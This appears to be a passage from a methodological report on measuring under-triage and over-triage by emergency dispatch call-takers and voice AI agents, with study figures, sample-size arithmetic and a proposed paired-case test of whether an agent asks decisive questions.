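The organisation responsible for MPDS, whose codes the Quebec service uses, objects to judging dispatch by what crews find. Its reply to the Quebec study, *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025), argues that a patient whom paramedics find stable was not necessarily over-triaged. Anyone over 35 with chest pain needs a prompt assessment by a skilled crew, whatever the crew then finds. The reply also objects that the study counted three different priority levels as "urgent", including one for which MPDS recommends responding without lights and sirens by default.

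They are defending their own product, but they are right that a decision can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to misses. A call-taker who gives a low priority to a vague ache that proves to be a heart attack has made a different mistake from one who ignores the words "crushing chest pain".

Expert review of the recording can separate those two cases, although experts often disagree. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot built on a language model with invented patients, and took the majority view of up to five physicians as the right answer. The chatbot under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases, including 3 of the 312 on which all the physicians agreed and 25 of the 94 on which they did not. We cannot tell from these numbers alone whether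 the software was weak on difficult cases or the majority answer to them was doubtful. An evaluation should report results separately for cases on which the physicians agreed and cases on which they did not.

Expert reviewers can miss under-triage when a voice agent fails to ask a key question. If the agent never asks about breathing, the recording may sound like a routine call, and the reviewers will rate it as one.

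The best approach combines standards. The evaluator should first count misses from what crews or hospitals found. Clinicians who don't know what happened to the patient should then listen to every missed call and a sample of the others, and judge whether the caller gave a warning sign or would have if asked. The evaluator should publish both the total number of misses and the number that were avoidable. Palliative care needs its own category. In Vaud, a doctor had asked for no lights and sirens in 36 of the severe cases, mostly because the patient was receiving palliative care.

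### Callers whom nobody examines

The Vaud data leave out callers whom the centre passed to a nurse advice line or an on-call doctor, unless the doctor visited and decided the patient needed transport. Nicoletta and colleagues excluded 30,971 calls that ended in a cancellation or a refusal of transport. Both excluded groups probably included some missed emergencies, so the published miss rates may be too low. A voice agent that ends calls by itself would make this gap in the data much larger, because nobody would examine most of the people it had reassured.

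A service can look for under-triaged callers in later ambulance calls, emergency department visits and death records. These records are incomplete and partly reflect what callers chose to do. *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage* (Vainio, Soininen and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which only 66.5% of patients followed telephone advice to go to an emergency department. Over-triage is also hard to measure from records. *Correlation between the accuracy of the emergency response centre's urgency assessment*, a Finnish study, finds that the share of patients whom ambulance crews leave at home is an easy to measure but ambiguous sign of it.

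Ringing back a random sample of callers helps to estimate how many emergencies an agent misses. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 calls and sends 1,000 of them to the ambulance service, which finds 100 emergencies. Three of the other 9,000 callers later ring again and turn out to have had emergencies, so the agent missed 3 of 103 known emergencies, or 3%. The service then rings back 900 of the 9,000, chosen at random, and finds 2 emergencies. That suggests about 20 in the whole group and a miss rate of 20 out of 120, or 17%. Because the sample found only two emergencies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 42%. The service needs a much larger sample to narrow that range, but it cannot rely on the 3%.

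### Weighting errors by severity and delay

A miss rate counts a slightly slow ambulance and no ambulance as the same error. Of the 561 under-triaged patients in the Vaud study, 446 had a score of 4, the lowest that counted as severe. Another 100 scored 5, seven scored 6 and eight scored 7. The miss rate fell from 18% at a score of 4 to 2% at a score of 7. The study attributes the eight cases that scored 7 to deliberate decisions by call-takers who believed that death was certain or that palliative care was appropriate. Most of the 561 also lost little time, since an ambulance left immediately for 467 of them, only without lights and sirens. The other 94 had a delayed departure.

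Official response targets give a rough idea of how long a lower priority could delay an ambulance, though they don't cover callers whom the software tells to rest at home. In Norwegian towns, an ambulance should arrive within 12 minutes in 90% of "acute" cases and within 30 minutes in 90% of "urgent" ones, so moving a patient down one level could add 18 minutes. In Finland, patients in the lowest priority group that still gets an ambulance may wait two hours.

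An evaluation can include these differences by giving each kind of error a weight. Suppose two systems each miss 20 of 400 emergencies. One sends all 20 patients an ambulance without sirens. The other does this for 15 patients and tells 5 to stay at home. If clinicians assign 1 point to a slower ambulance and 20 points to no ambulance, the totals are 20 and 115, although both systems have a miss rate of 5%.

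The weights are value judgements, so the service should fix them before it sees any results, also publish the unweighted counts, and check whether different weights would change the ranking. The service will have little outcome research to guide its choice of weights. The Vaud paper notes that not enough evidence shows that prioritising ambulances improves outcomes in conditions other than cardiac arrest.

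The evaluator should also measure the time from pick-up to the right response, and report the slowest calls as well as the average. If an agent spends three minutes on an address and a date of birth before it transfers a cardiac arrest call, its disposition is correct, but the patient has gone three minutes without chest compressions.

### How over-triage harms other patients

Over-triage can harm other patients by tying up ambulances. How much it does so depends on whether the system only decides who gets an ambulance first or also decides who gets one at all. Every patient in the Vaud study got an ambulance, so over-triage there mainly changed who came first. If a voice agent sends ambulances to people who don't need them, it also increases the number of ambulance jobs.

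Suppose a town has four ambulances, each job takes an hour, and an average of two calls an hour arrive at random. Standard queueing arithmetic shows that all four ambulances will be busy for about 10% of calls, which a neighbouring town must then cover. If over-triage adds one job an hour, the figure rises to about 21%. A 50% increase in jobs therefore more than doubles the chance that a patient in cardiac arrest finds no local ambulance free.

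A percentage cannot show this effect, because the same over-triage rate may be harmless at four in the morning and dangerous on a Saturday night. Services should also report the ambulance hours that over-triage adds and the change in response times for the most urgent patients, broken down by time of day.

### Which thresholds exist

The best-known limits come from trauma care. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives American targets of at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. It defines under-triage as the share of seriously injured patients whom ambulance crews take to a hospital that is not a trauma centre, so the 5% is a miss rate. Linder and colleagues compared the same 5% with a false omission rate, which is much easier to keep low.

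Few services meet the targets. A review cited by Newgard and colleagues found under-triage of 14% to 34%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* mentions a looser Dutch limit of 10% and says that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets either limit with acceptable over-triage. Reducing under-triage can sharply increase over-triage. In *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit of the Swedish On Scene Injury*, researchers applied a prediction model to Norwegian trauma records and found that setting it to cut under-triage from 56% to 5% would have raised over-triage from 31% to 61%. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), revised in July 2025, lists both rates among the figures that trauma centres should review, without a limit beside them.

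Dispatch has no agreed limits for over-triage or under-triage. Thirty-one experts met in 2004 to set standards for research on ambulance services but did not reach agreement on either, according to the Vaud paper. Bohm and Kurland suggested in 2018 that the field would need common standards for reporting accuracy before it could agree on acceptable levels. Recent work on AI has not settled the limits. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no authoritative consensus exists for remote symptom guidance in adults, and Alamoudi and colleagues reported in October that AI triage in primary care still lacks agreed evidence thresholds.

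Patwardhan and colleagues therefore set their own limits before the test, partly borrowing from trauma care. The chatbot had to under-triage less than 5% of urgent cases, send less than 15% of non-urgent cases to self-care, and keep over-triage below 30%. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval, not just the measured rate, had to be below each limit. The chatbot passed on over-triage, at 11%, but failed on urgent cases, under-triaging 6.9% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 9.8%). To pass, it could have under-triaged at most 11 of the 406 urgent cases, or 2.7%.

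Services should copy this method, but they need a better reason for choosing 5%. In field triage, an under-triaged patient is already with an ambulance crew and on the way to a hospital, whereas a caller under-triaged by a voice agent may be alone. A 5% limit might be reasonable if under-triage means that a patient waits 30 minutes instead of 12, but it would be hard to defend if it means that a patient in cardiac arrest gets no ambulance. Each limit should specify the denominator, the reference standard, the conditions it covers and the degree of confidence required.

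### How many emergencies a test needs

A system that misses no emergencies in a small test may still be unsafe. If its true miss rate is 5%, it has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of handling 60 emergencies in a row correctly. A perfect score on 60 emergencies therefore only just rules out a 5% miss rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Emergencies tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
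|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One of the studies in Alamoudi and colleagues' review reported 100% sensitivity after a symptom checker recognised 10 emergencies out of 10. A sample that small is compatible with a checker that misses a quarter of emergencies. Even with 300 emergencies, the highest plausible miss rate is 1% if the checker misses none, and a single miss raises it to about 1.6%.

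The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred recordings of the same script with different names and addresses do not count as 300 independent cases. Patwardhan and colleagues removed 26 of their 800 generated cases because they were near-duplicates of others.

If a condition appears in 0.66% of live calls, collecting 300 cases will take about 46,000 calls on average (300 divided by 0.0066, rounded up). Because the number of cases varies by chance, a service would need about 50,000 calls to be 95% sure of getting 300 cases. A centre that receives 100 calls a day would need well over a year to collect them.

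A quicker way is to test the system on archived recordings of known emergencies. This can measure the miss rate, which needs only emergency calls, but not the false omission rate or the positive predictive value, which depend on how common emergencies are among real callers. Archives also tend to leave out emergencies that nobody recognised, which may be the hardest to detect.

### Results by condition, language, age and sex

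An overall miss rate can look acceptable even when the rate for one group of callers is dangerously high. Suppose a system misses 50 of 1,000 emergencies, or 5%. It could be missing 27 of the 900 emergencies reported by English speakers, or 3%, and 23 of the 100 reported by Spanish speakers, or 23%.

Human dispatchers already under-triage some groups more than others. Among severely injured patients around Oslo, Nilsbakken and colleagues found that women had 81% higher odds than men of getting too low a priority, after adjusting for age, type of injury and other factors. Patients over 66 had 1.7 times the odds of younger adults. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* shows a similar gap between women and men on arrival at hospital in 2023, when trauma teams did not meet 29.7% of severely injured women and 21.7% of severely injured men. Software trained on past dispatch decisions could learn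 the same errors.

Evaluations of AI triage have rarely checked whether it is equally accurate for different groups of patients. Alamoudi and colleagues found four studies that tested AI triage tools with real patients in primary care. All of the tools followed fixed rules or decision trees. Three studies recorded age and sex, but none recorded language or compared triage accuracy between groups.

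Results by condition should use the diagnosis from the reference standard, not the label the call-taker or software chose. If an agent records a stroke as a fall, a table based on the agent's labels will leave that patient out of the stroke row. Vague labels make this worse. In Vaud, call-takers filed 469 of the 561 under-triaged cases under "undefined problem".

Each group needs its own sample. If one caller in ten speaks Spanish, finding 300 Spanish-speaking callers with the condition above would take about 460,000 calls. Most services would have to pool recordings with other centres, and some groups would still be small. The service should publish the results for those groups anyway, with the counts, so that buyers can see when it is still unknown whether the system is safe for those callers. If the system misses one of 12 emergencies, for example, its true miss rate could plausibly be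 anything from under 1% to 38%.

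## How accurate human call-takers are

Because dispatch has no agreed limit on missed emergencies, a voice AI maker is likely to argue that its system does at least as well as current call-takers. Supporting that claim requires knowing how accurate call-takers are, but published figures vary widely. For cardiac arrest alone, studies have found that call-takers recognise from 14% to 98% of cases.

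### Emergency dispatch

The 2018 review by Bohm and Kurland gives these ranges, drawn from 18 studies published between 2012 and 2017:

| What call-takers had to recognise | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 65.9% to 93.0% | 32.3% to 99.6% |
| Stroke | 53.3% to 86.4% | 26.6% to 98.6% |
| Acute coronary syndrome, including heart attacks (one study) | 82.6% | Not reported |
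| High priority, whatever the condition | 78.0% to 95.9% | 15.4% to 83.8% |

Sensitivity alone is not enough to rank these services. Call-takers in Salt Lake City who used the MPDS stroke tool recognised 86% of strokes, but they flagged nearly three quarters of the patients who had not had a stroke. Call-takers in Berlin recognised only 53% of strokes but wrongly flagged only 3% of the other patients. Strokes can be hard to recognise from a caller's description. In Salt Lake City, call-takers filed more than one stroke patient in ten under "sick person" and another one in ten under falls.

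Bohm and Kurland did not combine the results into an average. Some studies used a hospital diagnosis as the reference standard, and others used the ambulance crew's assessment. Definitions of specificity and over-triage also differed between studies, as did the kinds of crew the ambulance services could send. On GRADE, a widely used scale for rating evidence, Bohm and Kurland scored 13 of the 18 studies very low, four low and one moderate, largely because nearly all of the studies used existing records.

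A later and larger review, *Diagnosis of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest by emergency medical dispatch* (Drennan, Geri and colleagues, 2020), covered 47 studies for the international committee that assesses the evidence on resuscitation. Median sensitivity was 79%, ranging from 46% to 98%, so in the typical study call-takers missed about one cardiac arrest in five. The only study of children, based on 122 cardiac arrests, found 71% sensitivity.

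Drennan and colleagues did not pool the results of the studies they reviewed either, and one of the main reasons was that some studies covered every emergency call and others only unconscious patients. A study of every call includes thousands of people with sprained ankles and sore throats, who are easy to tell apart from patients in cardiac arrest, so specificity comes out close to 100%. A study of unconscious patients includes only the difficult cases. A maker could therefore make its software look more specific than human call-takers just by testing it on a wider mix of calls.

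Researchers also disagree about what counts as recognising a cardiac arrest. *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017) compared 16 studies, including the Italian one with the 14% figure. Six relied only on the dispatch code, three looked for particular words in the recording, one counted any call to which the service sent two ambulances, and three gave no definition. If a call-taker enters the code for "unconscious" but coaches the caller through chest compressions, a study that relies only on the code would count the arrest as missed, while one that looks for particular words could count it as recognised. Many of the studies also left out patients who were not yet in cardiac arrest during the call, or callers who were not beside the patient, though software that handles live calls will get both kinds of call.

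The most recent review, Larribau's thesis *Advances in the accuracy of emergency medical dispatch and remote triage* (2024), covers 53 studies from the previous seven years. It reports that the studies' quality had improved considerably, but few had formally followed STARD, the standard guideline for reporting diagnostic accuracy. Larribau proposes that each study use a single reference standard from a list of five, which would make future results easier to compare.

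### How the definition of an emergency changes the baseline

A large Swedish study shows how much call-takers' measured accuracy depends on which patients count as emergencies. Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues (2022), in *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, compared the priorities dispatchers assigned in 2015 with the crews' first assessments. Among patients whose calls a dispatcher had handled alone, crews rated 45% as red (life-threatening) or orange (potentially life-threatening), the top two colour bands. Dispatchers had given the highest priority to only 54.6% of these red or orange patients.

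That is far below the range in the 2018 review. But if only the red patients count as emergencies, the same dispatchers caught 66% (1,809 of 2,727). In Perth, Australia, call-takers caught 93% of patients in a time-critical condition, although only about 6% of their top-priority calls turned out to be critical. The Perth call-takers may have been better or more cautious, but counting only time-critical patients also made the test easier.

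The Swedish dispatchers could ask a nurse for help, and they did so in about 5% of the calls. Sensitivity for the red and orange patients in those calls was 29.6%. The dispatchers chose when to ask, and probably did so when a call was confusing, so the low figure does not show that nurses made the decisions worse. A voice agent that handles simple calls and passes the rest to staff could create the same effect. The staff's miss rate would rise even if they worked exactly as before, and the agent would look better than the staff. A service should measure its staff's accuracy before it installs the agent, or assign calls to the agent and the staff at random.

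These Swedish figures cover only patients who got an ambulance. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, a study of 12,653 patients with suspected COVID-19, also followed those who did not. Call-takers sent an ambulance to 95% of the patients who died or needed organ support within 30 days, but they did so by sending one to 84% of all the patients. Of the 2,000 who got no ambulance, 70 died or needed organ support.

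### Triage for less urgent care

On a health line or an out-of-hours doctors' service, most callers are not in danger, so the service can easily look safe. Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, reviewed research up to March 2010 and arrived at three very different figures:

| Contacts studied | Average share handled safely |
|---|---|
| All real patients (10 studies) | 97% |
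| Real patients with highly urgent problems (5 studies) | 89% |
| Simulated patients with high-risk problems (10 studies) | 46% |

Huibers and colleagues counted a contact as safe unless the call-taker under-triaged the patient, so over-triage also counted as safe. The 97% safety rate includes the many callers who were never at risk, so the 89% rate, which leaves them out, is more informative.

The 46% comes from studies using simulated patients, who ring a service and present a fixed case. Results in the individual studies ranged from 9% to 100%. Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, for example, tested 17 Dutch centres this way in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (2008). Researchers write each case to have one right answer, so any departure from it is easy to spot. With real calls, experts usually judge the decision afterwards and may accept several answers as reasonable. Huibers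 and colleagues thought that studies of real patients were more valid, but that simulated patients allowed more objective measurement. Most of this research is old. The earliest study in the review dates from 1989, and six of the ten with simulated patients tested emergency departments and urgent care centres rather than out-of-hours services.

A voice agent that handled 80% of simulated emergencies safely would look dangerous compared with the 97% but impressive compared with the 46%. Only the 46% comes from a similar test, which also used simulated patients, and even then the cases would differ. This context is easily lost when other papers repeat the figures. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) cites the 46% as the result for "high-risk groups" without mentioning that the patients were simulated.

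In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (2020), Graversen, Christensen and colleagues asked 24 physicians to assess recordings of 1,294 real calls to two Danish out-of-hours services. General practitioners answer the phone at one service. At the other, nurses answer using decision-support software, and physicians from various specialities take some of the calls.

| | General practitioners | Nurses with software | Other physicians |
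|---|---|---|---|
| Calls assessed | 423 | 430 | 441 |
| Under-triage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Over-triage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Average length of call | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 1 s |

The percentages are shares of all calls, so they are not miss rates, and they exclude errors that the assessors considered mild. The nurses under-triaged about half as many patients as the general practitioners did, but they over-triaged twice as many and took longer. The comparison is based on roughly 16 under-triaged calls for the nurses and 31 for the general practitioners. It also cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the nurses' training or the way each service works.

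Only one physician assessed each call, and the assessors tended to give higher ratings to colleagues with their own background. No nurses sat on the panel, so this bias could only have lowered the nurses' ratings. The assessors rated all three groups lower on how they dealt with possible signs of a critical illness. Where this item applied, they rated the handling as poor in 37% of the nurses' calls, 43% of the general practitioners' and 55% of the other physicians'.

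Graversen and colleagues excluded calls with poor sound, calls in which language made triage difficult, and calls from people who were not with the patient. These exclusions made sense for comparing three groups of professionals, but they make the results a poor baseline for a voice agent, which will have to handle all of these calls. An evaluator who wants to use the Danish figures should apply the same exclusions to the agent's calls and report its results on the excluded calls separately.

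### Non-clinicians and clinicians on NHS 111

In the study by Sexton and colleagues, non-clinicians and clinicians triaged the same 98,946 calls. The non-clinicians were more sensitive but less specific than the clinicians, for both emergency department visits and hospital admissions. At the threshold of care within six hours, the non-clinicians caught 94.1% of the patients who were later admitted to hospital, and the clinicians caught 81.5%. At a stricter threshold of care within one hour, the non-clinicians' specificity for emergency department visits was 65.4%, compared with 97.7% for the clinicians.

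The difference matters most for the sickest patients. Emergency department staff judged that 3,003 of the patients needed immediate or very urgent care. The clinicians had told 493 of them (16%) that they could wait longer than six hours or needed no urgent care. The non-clinicians had given such a low priority to only 159 (5%). Some of these patients may have got worse after the clinician's call.

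Sexton and colleagues do not recommend using the non-clinicians' triage alone, because its low specificity would create too much avoidable work for ambulances and hospitals. A voice agent that performed as well as the non-clinicians would therefore still need clinicians to check its decisions. A service that removed that check to save money should compare the agent with the whole two-step process.

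### What an average hides

The clinicians in the English study worked for three services that had a similar mix of staff and used the same software. But the odds of potential under-triage were about seven times as high at one service as at another when measured by how urgent the emergency department considered the case, and between five and six times as high when measured by hospital admission. Sexton and colleagues adjusted both figures for patients' ages, symptoms and other characteristics.

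Individual clinicians varied even more. For patients who later went into hospital, the odds of under-triage were about 16 times as high for a clinician near the top of the range as for one near the bottom. If a typical clinician under-triaged 1.5% of calls, the overall rate, that ratio would mean a range of about 0.4% to 6%. The odds were also higher in calls shorter than five minutes and in calls between midnight and 6 a.m.

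A service should not estimate such a range from its staff's raw error counts. The 253 clinicians in the study handled about 390 calls each on average, so a typical clinician would have had about six of these errors, and chance could easily double or halve that number. Sexton and colleagues used a statistical model that separates differences between clinicians from chance. Some of the remaining gap may reflect how clinicians recorded their decisions, since the urgency they entered did not always have to match what they told the patient.

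A voice agent as accurate as the average clinician would help callers who would otherwise have reached a weaker one, and harm those who would have reached one of the best. If one call-taker tends to dismiss chest pain in young women, a caller who rings again will probably reach somebody else, but the same fault in a voice agent would affect every young woman with chest pain, and ringing again wouldn't help. An evaluation should therefore report the spread of human results alongside the average, and check whether the agent's misses are concentrated in one kind of call.

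### The service callers would otherwise get

Accuracy studies cover only answered calls, so they leave out callers who hung up while waiting in a queue. One of the main reasons for installing a voice agent is to answer those callers sooner.

Suppose 1,000 people with a real emergency ring a non-emergency line in a year. If 100 of them hang up before anyone answers, and staff recognise 90% of the emergencies among the other 900, the staff catch 810. An AI agent that answers at once and recognises 85% of all 1,000 would catch 850, which is 40 more than the staff, even though it recognises a smaller share of the emergencies it answers.

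This result depends on what happens to the people who hang up. If 60 of them ring back and get through, the staff will recognise 54 more emergencies, or 864 in total, and the agent will no longer recognise more than they do. Others may dial 911 and get help sooner than they would have from the agent. A service that wants to count unanswered calls in the agent's favour should trace a sample of those callers through repeat calls and 911 records.

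The comparison also depends on the time of day. New Orleans uses its agent only when every call-taker is busy, so its callers would otherwise have to wait. An agent that answers every call on a county line also replaces staff who would have picked up immediately at three in the morning. A single figure for the whole day would hide a loss of accuracy at night behind the time saved during the evening rush. The county may find that it should use the agent only when the queue passes a certain length.

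Not all software replaces a call-taker. Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom worked for companies that make digital triage tools, considered symptom checkers worse than seeing a doctor but probably better than searching the internet. Being better than an internet search is a reasonable standard for an app that people consult before deciding whether to call anyone, but not for an agent that answers a number people ring because they expect to reach a person.

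A service could also spend its money on training call-takers. Drennan and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned 157 dispatchers to simulation training or no extra training. In difficult cardiac arrest calls, the dispatchers given simulation training recognised the need for chest compressions 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the others. In another study, a programme of teaching, simulation and feedback raised recognition of cardiac arrest from 89% to 95%. A system that outperforms untrained staff may do no better than staff with a few days of training, so a service that has neglected training should not treat its current results as the best people can achieve.

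### Matching people or exceeding them

There is a serious case for asking a voice system only to match the average call-taker. A service that relies on its staff has in practice accepted their miss rate. If it holds software to a much stricter standard, callers may keep waiting for a person who is no more accurate. An equally accurate system can still improve the service by answering sooner or giving call-takers more time for difficult calls.

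Evaluations should require more than matching human call-takers, partly because the human baseline can be weak. A system could match the Swedish dispatchers and still give a lower priority than needed to almost half of the patients whom crews rated red or orange. A system could also miss as many emergencies as the staff do but harm different patients. Suppose the staff and the software each miss 50 emergencies a year, but the staff's 50 are mostly vague cases and the software's include 20 callers who clearly said that someone had stopped breathing. Few people would consider that an equal service, because those 20 patients would have had help from the staff.

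Nguyen and colleagues recommend that makers of symptom checkers aim for the lower end of the error rates found in primary care telephone triage. By their figures, that would mean an under-triage rate of about 10% instead of 19%. They also conclude that there is too little evidence to recommend any acceptable error rate.

"Matching" also needs a definition, because no test can prove that two miss rates are identical. Researchers usually set a margin and test whether the new system could be worse by more than that. If staff recognise 79% of cardiac arrests and the margin is five percentage points, a system that recognises 75% could pass a large enough test. In a region with 1,000 cardiac arrests a year, it would miss 40 more than the staff. Even this lenient test needs about 1,040 cardiac arrests assessed by staff and another 1,040 assessed by the system, assuming the two are equally accurate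 and the service wants an 80% chance of the system passing. The number falls if both assess the same calls.

How accurate a voice agent must be depends on what callers would get without it. If it answers only people who would otherwise be waiting in a queue, and transfers every possible emergency to staff, it can be less accurate than the staff and still leave callers better off. If it replaces a person who would have answered promptly, the service should require it to miss fewer emergencies than well-trained staff do on the same calls.

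## Testing whether the system asks the right questions

A voice agent can reach the right disposition by luck. Suppose a father says his five-year-old son has just vomited, and the agent advises keeping the boy at home and giving him sips of water. That advice is correct if the boy has an upset stomach. But if the agent never asked whether he had hit his head, it would have given the same advice about a boy with a head injury. Few vomiting children have a head injury, so an evaluator who checks only dispositions could review hundreds of calls before finding the fault.

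### The Dutch standardised callers

Derkx and colleagues designed their study of 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres to detect this kind of luck. Trained lay people posing as patients or parents rang the centres in the evening. Over a year, they presented seven cases three times each to every centre, for a total of 357 calls. The centres had agreed that researchers might test them but did not know they had been chosen, and none reported spotting a fake caller. A panel of general practitioners had listed between 9 and 15 obligatory questions for each case, and two raters checked every transcript against the list.

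On average, the call-takers asked 21% of the obligatory questions. They chose the right level of urgency in 58% of calls and underestimated it in 41%. Four of the seven cases needed only self-care advice, so a service that told every caller to stay at home would have scored 57%, almost as high as the call-takers.

Six of the cases formed three pairs. The two callers in a pair told the same story and gave the same answers, except for one fact, which they revealed only if the call-taker asked about it. That fact changed the right advice from self-care to seeing a doctor that evening.

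| Problem | Fact that callers gave only if asked | Correct advice without the fact | Correct advice with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Irregular use of malaria tablets | 94% | 22% |
| Child who has vomited | Head injury a few hours earlier | 96% | 2% |

Each percentage comes from 51 calls, so 2% is a single call. In the third pair, the parent first asked whether to give the child paracetamol. If the call-taker asked about a head injury, the parent remembered that the boy had fallen that afternoon and had a swelling on the back of his head. The 96% would look excellent in a study that included only the child who had not fallen, but the 2% shows that call-takers gave almost every parent the same advice.

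Asking the right question did not guarantee the right decision. One call-taker learned about the bruises, realised that "there might be something wrong with your blood", and told the caller to see a doctor the following week. General practitioners rang back six of the callers with a fever who had mentioned their malaria tablets, and advised four to look after themselves. The centre that asked the highest share of obligatory questions (42%) gave the right advice in only 52% of calls, which was below average. Call-takers also asked many questions that did not help to establish how urgent the problem was. For example, they often asked people with a nosebleed about allergies or high blood pressure.

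The study probably overstates how often real callers come to harm. A worried parent might mention a fall without being asked, and Derkx and colleagues left out the most urgent cases, which call-takers tend to handle better. The 21% also depends on the length of the panel's lists. A call-taker who asked the parent of the vomiting child only about a head injury would have asked one of 15 obligatory questions, but could still have given the right advice in both versions. The paired results are therefore stronger evidence of poor questioning than the 21%.

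### A paired-case test for a voice agent

An evaluator can test a voice agent in the same way, using the hazard analysis to find facts that would change the disposition but that callers may not think to mention. Clinicians then write two versions of each case, one with the fact and one without, and agree on the right disposition for each version and the questions an agent needs to ask. A second group of clinicians should check that the cases are realistic, as in the Dutch study.

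The agent should pass a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. If it gives everyone the same advice, whether to rest or to go to hospital, it will be right in half of the individual cases but will pass none of the pairs.

Next, the evaluator decides what the caller will say. The script needs an opening line, answers to the questions the agent is likely to ask, and a default answer to anything else. It also needs a rule for whether the parent remembers the fall when the agent asks an open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" Either is realistic, so the evaluator could test one parent who remembers and one who doesn't. If a language model plays the caller, somebody should read the transcripts and discard calls in which the model revealed the hidden fact without being asked or invented a symptom.

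The evaluator should then repeat each call, because an agent built on a language model may ask different questions each time. Derkx and colleagues calculated that three calls per case were enough to compare the centres' average scores reliably, but three are too few to find an occasional lapse. If an agent fails to ask about a head injury in one call out of ten, there is a 73% chance that it will ask in all three. With 30 calls, the chance of seeing at least one lapse rises to 96%. The evaluator also needs many different pairs.

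Each call should get four separate scores. For the child with the head injury, they might look like this:

| What to score | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Questions | The agent asks about a fall or a blow to the head |
| Interpretation | The agent's record of the call includes the fall and marks it as a reason for concern |
| Disposition | The agent arranges for a doctor to see the child that evening |
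| Advice on calling back | The agent tells the parent which changes to watch for and whom to ring if they appear |

If the agent arranges the appointment without asking about the head, the evaluator should record the disposition as correct but unsupported. When the agent gets the disposition wrong, a second test can help find the cause. The evaluator gives the language model a transcript in which someone has already asked about the head and heard about the fall. If the model then chooses the right disposition, it can interpret the answer, and the agent's questioning caused the error.

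Advice on calling back matters most in the milder version, where the child stays at home. The Dutch call-takers gave on average 40% of the advice that the panel had agreed on for home care and calling back, and only 26% for adults with a fever. Some gave none. An agent can recite the same closing advice in every call, so the evaluator should check that the advice fits the case. A parent who hears only "call back if anything changes" may not know that unusual sleepiness is a warning sign.

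Asking more questions also takes time. The evaluator should record how long the agent takes to reach the deciding question and how many unnecessary ones it asks first. Otherwise, an agent could earn a perfect score for its questions by asking every parent all 15.

### How dispatch centres audit questions

Many emergency services already check their call-takers' questions by reviewing recordings. Texas A&M EMS's *Dispatch Protocols* (2021), the rules of a university ambulance service, require a review of every call. Call-takers must reach 95% compliance in ProQA, the software that guides them through MPDS. That requirement comes from the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED), which sets the standards for using MPDS.

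Under the Santa Barbara County Sheriff's Office's *EMD Call Review* (2019), a coordinator emails the call-taker the recording and the audit report. Unless the call was compliant in every critical, major and moderate area, the call-taker has two weeks to listen to it, fill in a checklist and compare the results with the report.

These reviews can cover more than the script. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* (Claesson, Hult and colleagues, 2024) presents a Swedish template for auditing cardiac arrest calls. Its 12 mandatory items include whether the call-taker addressed consciousness and abnormal breathing, when they recognised the need for resuscitation, and when the first chest compression took place. An optional part covers whether they gave instructions assertively or passively. Experts approved the training package that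 includes the template, but its designers had not yet tested whether the package improves real calls.

Auditors can check criteria-based dispatch too. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* (2016) reports an audit of 299 Norwegian emergency calls. Researchers checked whether the call-taker had confirmed the location and the patient's state of consciousness within a minute. They also counted the more urgent criteria that the call-taker had left unchecked before choosing one. Facts that callers volunteered counted as much as answers to questions. Average adherence was 80%, but call-takers had used the criteria cards systematically in only 64% of calls.

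The Norwegian method suits voice AI better than checking whether the agent spoke each line. An agent that reads a script aloud will score close to 100% on that check, even if it misunderstands every answer. In the English calls that Kirby and colleagues analysed, call-takers who had asked about breathing and wakefulness at the start might not ask again, so a misread "yes" could go uncorrected. An audit should therefore record whether the agent asked each question and whether it got a usable answer. The auditor should not rely on the agent's language model to score the calls, because it might misread the same answer again.

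A single average score can also hide a dangerous omission. If 20 questions carry equal weight, an agent that never asks about breathing can still score 95%. Evaluators should set a separate pass mark for the critical questions and count the calls in which the agent left any of them unanswered.

### Whether compliance improves recognition

Following a protocol more closely can help call-takers recognise cardiac arrest, but it can also cause many more false alarms. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* covers 184 cardiac arrests at one English hospital, of which call-takers had coded 134 (72.8%) correctly. The researchers listened to recordings and noted how callers described each patient. Under the protocol, a patient who is unconscious and whose breathing is absent or abnormal should get a cardiac arrest code. Callers had given such a description in 79.8% of the arrests,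 so perfect compliance would have raised sensitivity from 72.8% to that level, but lowered specificity from 99.4% to 95.7%.

The seven-point gain amounts to about 13 more recognised arrests. The researchers estimated specificity from roughly 14,000 other calls with similar dispatch codes. Among those calls, perfect compliance would have produced about 600 false alarms instead of 74, or about 40 extra false alarms for each additional arrest recognised. The gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 15.7.

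Call-takers may have recognised some of the missed arrests only after choosing a code. They had 60 seconds to choose one, and in 12 of the 50 arrests they missed, they went on to give resuscitation instructions. If those 12 count as recognised, sensitivity was already 79.3%. A voice agent should therefore keep listening after it chooses a disposition, and some test callers should mention the decisive symptom late in the call.

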